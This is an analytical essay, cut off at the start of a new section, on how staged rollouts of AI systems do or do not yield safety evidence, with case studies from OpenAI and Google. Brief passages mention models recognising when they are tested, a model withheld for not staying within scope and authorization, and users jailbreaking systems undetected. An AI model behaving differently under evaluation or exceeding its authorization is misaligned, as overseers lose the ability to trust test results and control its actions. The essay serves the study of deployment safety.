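# Staged rollouts of AI systems as a source of safety evidence

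## What a staged rollout is and what it is meant to show

In a staged rollout, a developer gives a new AI system to a few users first, then expands access to it, or its functions or autonomy, in steps. Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model this way in the autumn of 2026. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that on 30 September Google gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Two weeks later, Google opened it to software developers and paying subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

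Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Those two weeks may have been a precaution, a test, or both. The difference matters for judging whether Google had good grounds for the wider release, because a precaution can work perfectly without teaching the developer anything.

### The phases

A staged rollout is divided into phases, each with a fixed group of users and fixed permissions. There is no standard list of phases, and companies name them as they like. In July 2026 Google renamed an early stage for new features in its office software from "Alpha" to "Beta", which its *Gemini Alpha is now Gemini Beta* (2026) describes as "solely a branding change". Who can use the system and what they can do with it are a safer guide to a phase than its name.

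The earliest phase is internal use by the developer's own staff. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Developers draw on this use for evidence. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against the intentions of the people it works for) based on the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

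Trusted testers are outside people or organisations the developer chooses for early access. Google finds many of its testers through a programme called Fairwind. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes the programme as open to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that maintain widely used software. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets these organisations, admits only approved teams within them, and forbids them to share or resell their access.

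A limited preview is any phase before general availability that is open only to selected users or to a capped number of users. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) reports an example of selection, in which OpenAI gave a "small group of trusted partners" access in June 2026. With a cap, the developer limits the number of users and admits people from a waiting list, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. A cap limits the amount of use but does not select for more careful or expert users.

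Many customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's servers and receive answers. Because the model never leaves those servers, the developer can log requests, limit their rate and cut a customer off. In phased API access, the developer opens the API to successive groups or adds functions in stages, such as plain queries first and fine-tuning (further training of the model on a customer's own data) later.

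In a percentage rollout, the developer gives the new version to a random share of its users, say 1 per cent and then 10 per cent, while everyone else stays on the old one. Online services have long released ordinary software this way. Because the users are chosen at random, even a small share of them has roughly the same mix of people and tasks as the whole.

General availability begins when anyone eligible can use the system without the developer selecting them, though eligibility can still be narrow. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access on 13 October for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that people on the free plan still had no access. Argon was generally available in the sense used here, but users had to pay.

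The older term "staged release" once had a somewhat different meaning. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman defined it as releasing a system in stages over a predetermined time, with intervals for work such as watching for malicious actors and researching possible harms. Her main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes during 2019, releasing a larger model at each stage. Developers of hosted models can now keep one model on their servers and change only who can access it and how. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, gives advice that fits this practice in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It asks developers with a phased rollout to choose the guidance for their current stage and return to the guidance as the release progresses.

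### Limiting harm and gathering evidence

Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, gave CNBC two reasons for Argon's restricted start, according to Voice of Sikkim. "Starting this rollout in this way gives us more confidence," she said, and it also gave defenders a model with strong defensive skills as soon as possible. The added confidence has to come from evidence. The head start can limit harm by letting defenders repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool.

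Some phases serve neither purpose. Google also offered 10,000 scientists six months of free access to its highest usage tier, and it admits them gradually as computing capacity allows, according to Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026), a Japanese report on the wider release. From outside, a phase caused by limited computing capacity can look much like a safety measure.

When a phase aims at both safety and evidence, the two aims can conflict. Suppose a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks by itself, has a hidden fault that makes it delete the wrong files once in every thousand ambiguous instructions. Professional engineers give it an ambiguous instruction in one session out of a hundred, and ordinary users do so in one out of five. Ten thousand sessions with the engineers would then contain about 100 ambiguous instructions and an expected 0.1 deletions,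 so there is a 90 per cent chance that the developer sees none. Ten thousand sessions with ordinary users would contain about 2,000 ambiguous instructions and an expected two deletions, so the developer has an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

The fault is twenty times rarer among the engineers, which makes them safer first users but also makes the fault proportionally harder to find. If the developer takes their clean record as grounds to open the agent to a million ordinary sessions a day, it should expect about 200 deletions daily. It could sensibly ask the engineers to write ambiguous instructions on purpose, but it would know to do this only if someone already suspected that ambiguity was the problem.

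Expert users find some things sooner. Google told reporters that early testers of Argon had found a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, one that other advanced models had missed. This is evidence about what the model can do. But Google had held Argon back to keep it from hackers, and a group of vetted defenders contains few people who would try to misuse it. If none of them tried in two weeks, Google learned almost nothing about how often the public would. Mynavi News also reports that members of Fairwind can use Argon without its cyber guardrails. Their use of that version cannot show how well the guardrails work, and the public version depends on them.

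### When a phase counts as evidence

Three terms from reliability engineering help describe what went wrong in the example. A mishap is the kind of harmful event that a safety claim is about, here the deletion of the wrong files. Exposure is the amount of use in which a mishap could have occurred, which developers can count in sessions, tasks, images or miles. The operational profile is the mix of users, tasks and conditions that a system encounters, with the frequency of each. The engineers and the ordinary users in the example ran the agent for the same number of sessions, but their operational profiles were very different, so the agent had very different numbers of chances to fail.

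For a phase to support a claim of safety, the developer needs:

1. a known amount of exposure, in a unit that fits the mishap;
2. relevant use, with an operational profile close to that of the wider release;
3. detection that would have caught a mishap if one had happened;
4. a stated claim, fixed before the phase begins, about which mishaps are rare enough and for which users;
5. a decision at the end that could go either way.

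The length of a rollout stage is a poor measure of how much the model has been used. Over two weeks, ten teams that run a model once a day produce 140 runs, while a thousand teams that run it a hundred times a day produce 1.4 million. Even the larger number helps only if somebody notices the failures, and a user who never checks which files an agent deleted will not report that it deleted the wrong ones.

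If a developer doesn't state what a rollout is meant to show, almost any outcome can pass for success. "We found no serious problems" may mean that the developer looked for a particular kind of mishap and ruled out its happening above a certain rate, or it may mean that nobody complained. Published test results can be similarly unclear. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on Argon, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that he had no way to tell what some scores and results meant.

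It is easy to overlook the requirement that the decision to widen access still be open. When Google announced Argon, it had already set prices and the order in which access would widen, though it gave no date. This is ordinary planning and does not prove that the outcome was settled, but it is hard for outsiders to tell what finding would have stopped the release. OpenAI provided a clearer case in late September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's reason, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders have more reason to take a company's release decisions seriously if it sometimes withholds a model.

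### "Proven in use"

Safety engineering has long had rules for learning from operation. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer use a component's service history as part of its safety case, an approach called "proven in use". ISO 26262 has a similar provision for road vehicles. The manufacturer must show that the history is for the specific configuration it now wants to use, that the earlier conditions of use were the same or similar enough, and that its records would have captured dangerous failures.

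These conditions follow from the way software fails. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and a fault has no effect until an input triggers it. A change to the code can add a fault that past use never tested, and new conditions can produce an input that never came up before. The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, which flew a different path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, a number grew too large for the space the program allotted to it, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

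AI rollouts fit these rules badly. Developers often adjust safeguards between phases, and sometimes they sell different versions of one model at the same time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to verified organisations, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). From months of good behaviour by verified users of Mythos, Anthropic would learn something about the shared model, but much less about Fable as the public uses it.

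Similar conditions are also hard to specify for a system that people use for almost anything. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. They add that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software. To meet the "proven in use" conditions strictly, a developer would have to keep all of these the same from one phase to the next, but widening access usually changes some of them.

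### The case for iterative deployment, and a doubt

OpenAI has made the best-known general argument for releasing AI systems gradually, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It therefore released new systems, with safeguards, to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improved them based on what it learned. In another 2023 statement, OpenAI said that deploying less powerful versions first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, and that a gradual transition would give the public and its institutions time to adapt.

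The claim that laboratory tests are limited has, if anything, grown stronger. Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's published safety documentation, reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore need to see real use, but a short phase with hand-picked users may not supply the kind they need.

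Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, has doubted that staging matters much in ordinary cases. He argued that few releases advance the frontier substantially, and that a gradual release gains little when the new model can do only slightly more than models already on sale. He also thought a developer would not need staging if it tested well enough to draw out any dangerous capability, kept a margin of safety in case the tests missed something, built safeguards that resist attack, and monitored for misuse. But he had the impression that no company yet did all of this very well. He tentatively proposed releasing frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or else giving fuller access only to trusted users and to as many others as the developer could actually monitor.

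However, he wrote that staged release would matter more once even a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. By his account, no model had shown the warning signs of such capabilities at the time.

By the end of 2026 that had changed. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Google assessed Argon and could not rule out that the model had reached several of the company's danger thresholds. Developers have behaved as if the exception applied. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to select customers in September, according to eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

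The size of the steps matters less in this range than Stein-Perlman assumes in his general argument. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about eleven weeks and performed similarly on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, yet it was the first model OpenAI released externally at its High threshold for AI self-improvement. His exception concerns misuse by outsiders, so it only partly covers this threshold. A model that can speed up AI research can do so inside the company that built it, and releasing it cautiously to customers does little to prevent that.

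## Early ways of limiting exposure at OpenAI, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI had been widening access to new systems in steps for about seven years when it released its GPT-6 models. In 2019, it held back the larger versions of GPT-2. From 2020, it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and reviewed the products that people wanted to build on it. In 2022, it capped the number of DALL·E 2 users. These limits all slowed the spread of a new system, but how much OpenAI could see of what people did with it varied greatly. It had to search internet forums for signs that GPT-2 was being misused, whereas it could count the images people made with DALL·E 2.

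### GPT-2: smaller models first

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a given text with coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

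Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* why OpenAI released smaller models first. Larger models tend to write better, which also makes them more useful to someone who wants to deceive. OpenAI hoped to apply what it learned from each model to the next, larger one.

Some of the research tested how convincing the text was. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch first ran a survey for which they picked the three or four most readable of every 20 stories a model produced. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

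Kreps and McCain then repeated the survey without hand-picking the stories, which is closer to how a spammer would work. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

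In November OpenAI wrote that these results made it more inclined to release the largest model, because the gain in credibility seemed low. The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become statistically significant with more respondents. They also found that 19 of the 200 readers gave the largest model's stories perfect marks, compared with 14 for the next largest model's. A gap that small could be due to chance, but a propagandist who can generate hundreds of stories and publish the best few cares more about how credible the best ones are than about the average.

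OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. A simple detector it released in May was right 88 per cent of the time on the smallest model and 74 per cent on the largest. When the models could choose only among the 40 likeliest next words, which makes their text more predictable, those figures rose to 97 and 93 per cent. By November the company had a better detector that was about 95 per cent accurate on the largest model. But OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate.

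A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine writing can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags, if few posts are machine-written. If a website receives 10,000 posts and a machine wrote 100 of them, the detector correctly flags 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts are human-written.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, and the resulting models quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of each. In a small first test, a detector built by other researchers did much worse on text from these models than on GPT-2's ordinary output.

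### What OpenAI could see of GPT-2 in use

Once OpenAI had published a model's weights, anyone could download them and run the model on their own machine. Nothing they typed or generated passed through OpenAI, so the company had no logs and could not count users or measure exposure. It knew about the uses that people advertised, such as a tool for completing computer code, a writing aid and Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the model.

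OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how they might misuse GPT-2, apparently because of the press attention in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI also saw some discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing code for either.

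Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this method. They divided possible attackers by skill and resources, and thought the less skilled groups were easier to observe. State-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and were also the hardest to monitor. The forums would have looked much the same if such a group had been using the model quietly.

OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. A spammer who found the 124-million-parameter model's output useless might well try a larger model later, so a lack of interest in the smaller model was also poor evidence of how people would use a larger one.

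OpenAI could monitor its research partners more closely. It worked with four organisations, and its standard agreement required each to report every four weeks and to write a final report. Partners also had to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them for publication, and OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds. Even so, a partner might hesitate to publish unfavourable findings about the company that controls its access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access in a staged release, partly to remove that worry and partly to bring in a wider range of uses.

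These partners could study the full-size, 1.5-billion-parameter model before its public release, so much of what OpenAI knew about it in November came from private research access. The company could have learned this without publishing any of the smaller models. Releasing those models added nine months in which misuse could have occurred, but OpenAI would have struggled to notice it.

### Could a finding have stopped the next step?

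OpenAI wrote in the August post that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could plausibly change its plan to release the largest one. But it did not specify what credibility score, detector accuracy or number of incidents would be enough.

The findings OpenAI already had gave it reasons both to release and to wait, and it released a model each time. In August it reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. It wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but the same post announced the release of a larger one. In November it treated the small rise in credibility as a reason to go ahead. The work on extremist text and the shortfall in detection were reasons to wait, but OpenAI released the model anyway, together with its detector.

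OpenAI may still have considered its evidence. It had seen many useful applications and little sign of planned misuse, and withholding the model was achieving less over time. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. Outside researchers also questioned the value of withholding GPT-2 in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate the model, argued that withholding it mainly slowed research on countermeasures, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the text they generated.

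Larger models were already public, but OpenAI said it continued the staged release partly to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". That was a reason to complete the sequence almost regardless of what the earlier steps had found. A visible campaign of abuse with the 774-million-parameter model would probably have delayed the last release, but little else in the programme seems likely to have done so.

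### GPT-3: reviewed access through an API

OpenAI changed its method for GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API to a limited group, in what it called a private beta, and did not publish the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave partly commercial reasons. It said that selling access would help pay for research and that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves. It also argued that an API was safer, because a developer cannot adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses. It said it chose a private beta over general availability because it could not foresee all the consequences, the same reason it later gave for iterative deployment.

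Would-be users had to join a waiting list, and by September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020). Developers who got in could experiment, but they needed a second approval before releasing a product to the public. OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, how risky it was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. They considered a product that let anyone generate any kind of text riskier than one with short outputs, a narrow topic or a person checking the text.

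OpenAI therefore had a record of what each product was supposed to do, and could compare it with the text passing through its servers. Nine months after the launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That was too much for people to read, so what the company learned from the text depended on what its automatic monitoring was set up to detect.

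The game AI Dungeon showed how much this monitoring could miss. Players typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote the next part of the story. Latitude, the game's developer, received early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. In March 2021 OpenAI wrote that it reviewed all applications and actively monitored for misuse. A month later a new monitoring system revealed that some players were using the game to write sexual stories involving children, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI.

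By then the game had used the more powerful model for more than six months. The game was clearly open-ended, which OpenAI's review criteria treated as a risk. Even if players had been writing such stories from the beginning, OpenAI's records from before April would not have shown them, because the system that found them was not yet in place.

OpenAI could have done nothing about a discovery like this with GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it could threaten to cut Latitude off. It changed its content policy, and AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* describes how the game's developers had to choose between building their own filter at very short notice and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. They launched a filter they called rushed because they thought OpenAI might shut them down.

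OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, after 17 months. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content. The company still reviewed products before launch. It also banned adult content, because its system could not yet reliably distinguish harmful uses of such content from acceptable ones. More people could now use GPT-3, but for a narrower range of purposes. This decision distinguished between uses more finely than any OpenAI had made about GPT-2.

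### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that the company had mainly prepared for influence operations, in which someone spreads misleading political content, and for people writing malware with Codex, its model for computer code. The company had designed its usage rules and monitoring around these risks.

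OpenAI then caught and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had not foreseen some kinds of misuse, and had foreseen others but not expected them to be so common. Spam may be one of the latter, since people on the forums had been discussing GPT-2's potential for spam in 2019.

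OpenAI learned one lesson from something close to an experiment. It had limited the length of the texts that GPT-3 could produce because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It later allowed a small number of customers to generate longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to think that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw attention to it, could be the greater risk. It published no figures from the pilot, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the result was.

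The Cornell surveys of 2019 had concentrated on the same kind of text, with readers judging whole news stories. The surveys may have measured credibility well enough, but to learn which kinds of misuse people would attempt, OpenAI needed users.

The account is good evidence that real use can correct a developer's predictions, but much weaker evidence of how common misuse was. OpenAI did not break down the misuse by type or report how much political disinformation it had found. Readers also cannot turn "hundreds of actors" into a rate, because OpenAI published how many words GPT-3 generated and how many applications used it, but not how many people used GPT-3 through those applications.

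The review process also affected what misuse OpenAI could observe. Someone planning an influence operation would have had to get a product approved or work covertly through somebody else's. A capable group might have lied successfully in its application, or it might have used a model with published weights instead. If OpenAI saw fewer influence operations than it had feared, the review may have kept such groups out, they may have escaped detection, or few of them may have been interested. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem when it asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

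OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. This claim is about the company's safeguards and could be true even if misuse was common. It depends heavily on detection, and AI Dungeon had shown how long detection could lag behind use.

### DALL·E 2: a capped number of users

In February 2022, before DALL·E 2 had its first users, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI then widened access over about six months and later published a timeline of the steps (OpenAI, 2022). The table combines that timeline with the usage figures OpenAI announced during the rollout.

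| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Use reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and trusted users | no figure |
| 18 May | up to 1,000 more people a week, from a waiting list | over 3 million images in total |
| 20 July | a million people, to be invited over the following weeks | no figure |
| 28 September | anyone who signed up | over 2 million images a day, from over 1.5 million users |

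Users were also limited to 50 images a day during the preview, according to an NPR reporter who had access (Michigan Public, 2022). The limit was meant to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers, so at least one of the caps had nothing to do with safety.

These figures are not quite consistent. At 50 images a day, 200 people would need 300 days to make 3 million images, and the preview had been running for less than seven weeks. Either OpenAI had let in many more people before 18 May, or the limit counted requests that each returned several images, or both. The number of users matters for the evidence because a few hundred hand-picked people will try fewer things than several thousand, even if they make the same number of images.

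### How many images broke the rules

Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that less than 0.05 per cent of "downloaded or publicly shared images" in the first phase were flagged as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015 per cent of downloaded or publicly shared images.

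The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied these percentages to all 3 million images and got 450 violations. But the rate covers only images that users downloaded or shared, and Jang did not say how many there were. If users downloaded or shared one image in ten, fewer than 150 images would have been flagged and about 45 at most confirmed as violations. There would be no published rate for the other 2.7 million. The figure of 450 overstates the violations that OpenAI confirmed among downloaded and shared images, and it could be too high or too low as a count of all the images that broke the rules.

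The narrower measure is reasonable for some harms, such as deceiving the public, since an image that nobody saves or shares cannot do that. The measure is less useful for learning how often the system produces prohibited images when someone asks for them, because a user who gets a shocking result by accident may just close the window.

The rate also reflects OpenAI's precautions during the preview. OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, which are an obvious way to deceive people. Jang believed the request had limited harm, but it also meant that the company learned less about what would happen without it. The count of confirmed flags also leaves out anything the monitoring missed, for which OpenAI gave no estimate.

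Despite these faults, the DALL·E 2 rate is the best measurement from OpenAI's early rollouts. It had a numerator and an approximate denominator, and OpenAI had nothing comparable for GPT-2.

### What OpenAI changed, and the jump in use

By 18 May, the preview had led OpenAI to improve its filters on users' written requests and adjust the automatic system that detected and responded to violations. OpenAI went on to reject uploaded images with realistic faces, as well as attempts to depict celebrities and prominent politicians. As The Decoder reported, it then let preview users share realistic faces of people who did not exist. OpenAI had replaced a blanket restriction with more specific safeguards while the number of users was still small.

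Users also flagged biased images, and OpenAI used these reports to develop and test a remedy. When a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter", the system began producing a more diverse set of people. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) described the company's content filters as more accurate too, but gave no figures for how many prohibited requests they had blocked before and after they were changed.

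The same announcement opened the beta to a million people. If OpenAI kept to its plan of admitting up to 1,000 people a week from 18 May, it had added at most about 9,000 users in the previous nine weeks, less than a hundredth of the number it was now inviting. In May it had written that it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system, but it had not explained how confident it would need to be for an increase of a given size.

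SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the end of the DALL·E 2 waiting list on 28 September. At the volume of use that OpenAI announced that day, people were making 3 million images every day and a half, as many as they had made in the whole period before 18 May. An early record is much weaker evidence when use grows this fast. A fault that appeared once in every ten million images would have had about a three in four chance of not appearing in the first 3 million, but in September it would have appeared about every five days.

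Violations would also have grown, to nearly 300 confirmed a day, if users had downloaded or shared every image in September and the confirmed rate had stayed just under 0.015 per cent. There is little reason to think the rate stayed the same. Improved filters should have lowered it, but OpenAI no longer chose most of the users, which may well have raised it. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited lessons from real use for the wider release but gave no new flag rate, so outsiders could not check whether the May result had held up.

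OpenAI also had competition that summer. Midjourney, another image generator, entered open beta in mid-July, within days of DALL·E 2's own beta, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as open source in August, as VentureBeat noted in its report on the end of the waiting list. OpenAI gave safety reasons for widening access, and the timing does not show that they were false. But as with GPT-2, the more easily people could get such a tool elsewhere, the less harm OpenAI could prevent by waiting, and it now also risked losing paying customers.

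Stability AI had also planned a staged release, offering Stable Diffusion on its servers first and releasing the weights later. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Nobody could take back the copies, and people could now make images on their own computers without any company tracking how many they made.

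## Who gets access first and what their use can show

When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to anyone who signed up, most of what it knew about misuse came from people it had invited or admitted from a waiting list. These early users differ from the public, and each step in getting access adds to the difference.

Developers usually invite skilled people who are unlikely to cause harm. These users tend to write clear requests, though they may also set harder tasks than most people would. Those who accept the invitation are probably keener on new technology than average, and they can usually read the language it is written in. The terms of access can narrow the tasks further, for instance when a company allows only security work. Users also decide which faults to report. An engineer with a contact at the company may report a small one, but somebody who has tricked the system into giving forbidden help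 will probably keep quiet.

### How the mix of uses changes the failure rate

Suppose the developer sorts all use into k kinds. Call the share of uses that belong to kind i fᵢ, and the failure rate within that kind rᵢ. The overall failure rate p is then:

p = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₖrₖ

Together the shares describe the operational profile. They change when access widens, so the overall rate can rise even if the developer has not changed the system.

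The table gives invented figures for a general-purpose assistant.

| Kind of use | Failures per 10,000 uses | Share in the preview | Share after wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests in English | 1 | 99% | 69% |
| Ordinary requests in other languages | 20 | 1% | 30% |
| Attempts to get forbidden help | 500 | 0% | 1% |

In the preview, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 1.2 failures per 10,000 uses. After the wide release, the same assistant fails about ten times as often, at a rate of 0.69 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.01 × 500, or about 11.7 per 10,000 uses.

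A developer that records which kind of use each failure came from can correct for part of this. It keeps the preview's failure rate for each kind of use but replaces each kind's share of requests with the share it expects later. This is called reweighting, and pollsters do something similar when their sample has too few young people. If the developer expects 30 per cent of requests to be in other languages but forgets about attackers, it estimates 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 20, or 6.7 failures per 10,000. That is much closer to the true rate than 1.2, but still little more than half of it.

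The developer may guess correctly that attackers will account for 1 per cent of use, but the preview provides no estimate of how often the system fails under attack, because nobody in the preview attacked it. That rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the overall figure could be anywhere from about 7 to about 107 failures per 10,000 uses. A preview ten times as large with the same kinds of users would not narrow that range.

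Rare kinds of use cause a milder version of the problem. In a preview of 100,000 uses, only 1,000 are in other languages. The developer should expect two failures among them, but has about a one in seven chance of seeing none. Reweighting would then multiply 30 per cent by a failure rate of zero, so the estimate would include no failures in other languages.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each kind stays the same when new people arrive. Bilingual professionals who write in Portuguese may ask simpler or clearer questions than people who speak only Portuguese, so the developer might need to divide that kind further. Uneven reporting also makes the measured rates wrong before any reweighting, as would happen if English speakers reported half of the failures they met and everyone else reported a tenth.

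### Google's AI search summaries

Google began testing AI summaries of search results in 2023 with users who opted in. In May 2024 it launched them for everyone in the United States under the name AI Overviews. Within days people were sharing strange answers, including a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's post *AI Overviews*, published about two weeks after the launch, explained what had happened. It described the company's preparations as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and tests on a proportion of search traffic. It did not mention how long the opt-in test had run, how many people had joined or what they had searched for, so outsiders cannot compare the volunteers' searches with the public's.

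Google said the new searches differed in that millions of people brought many queries it had not seen before, and some typed nonsense that seemed designed to produce errors. Its main example was "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked before screenshots of the answer spread. Few web pages treat the question seriously, a situation Google calls a "data void". The summary linked to a page that did address it, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The pizza advice was a different kind of error, in which the system treated sarcastic or mischievous forum posts as serious.

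A sample of typical queries would almost never include the question about rocks, and neither would a random share of search traffic. Random selection is normally the best protection against an unrepresentative group, but a random sample taken before the launch represents only the searches people made before it. After the first screenshots appeared, people went looking for more errors, which changed the mix of searches. Reweighting cannot easily correct for this, because the developer would have to predict the new mix in advance.

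Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reported a similar fault, where people entered made-up phrases and the summaries gave meanings for them. Few people type a made-up phrase when they want information, so someone has to think of trying it.

A test of a few hundred ordinary searches can reveal common errors. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis that the *New York Times* commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up, which found Google's AI summaries accurate about 90 per cent of the time. That figure may not apply to 2024, but a test of that size would reveal an error rate anywhere near one in ten. In 2024 Google said its own tests had found the summaries about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already showed above search results, but it gave no percentage for either. Google probably knew roughly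 how often the summaries were wrong about ordinary questions but did not foresee the errors on unusual ones.

Google did publish a narrower figure, reporting violations of its content policies, which cover harmful and obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. If "unique" means that Google counted each distinct query once, a bad answer seen by a million people would count the same as one seen by a single person. The figure also leaves out false answers that broke no policy, so it doesn't show whether those were rare or common.

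### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Google's volunteers at least used the same kind of product as the public. In a 2026 Anthropic preview, the users, their tasks and the safeguards all differed from those in the public release that followed.

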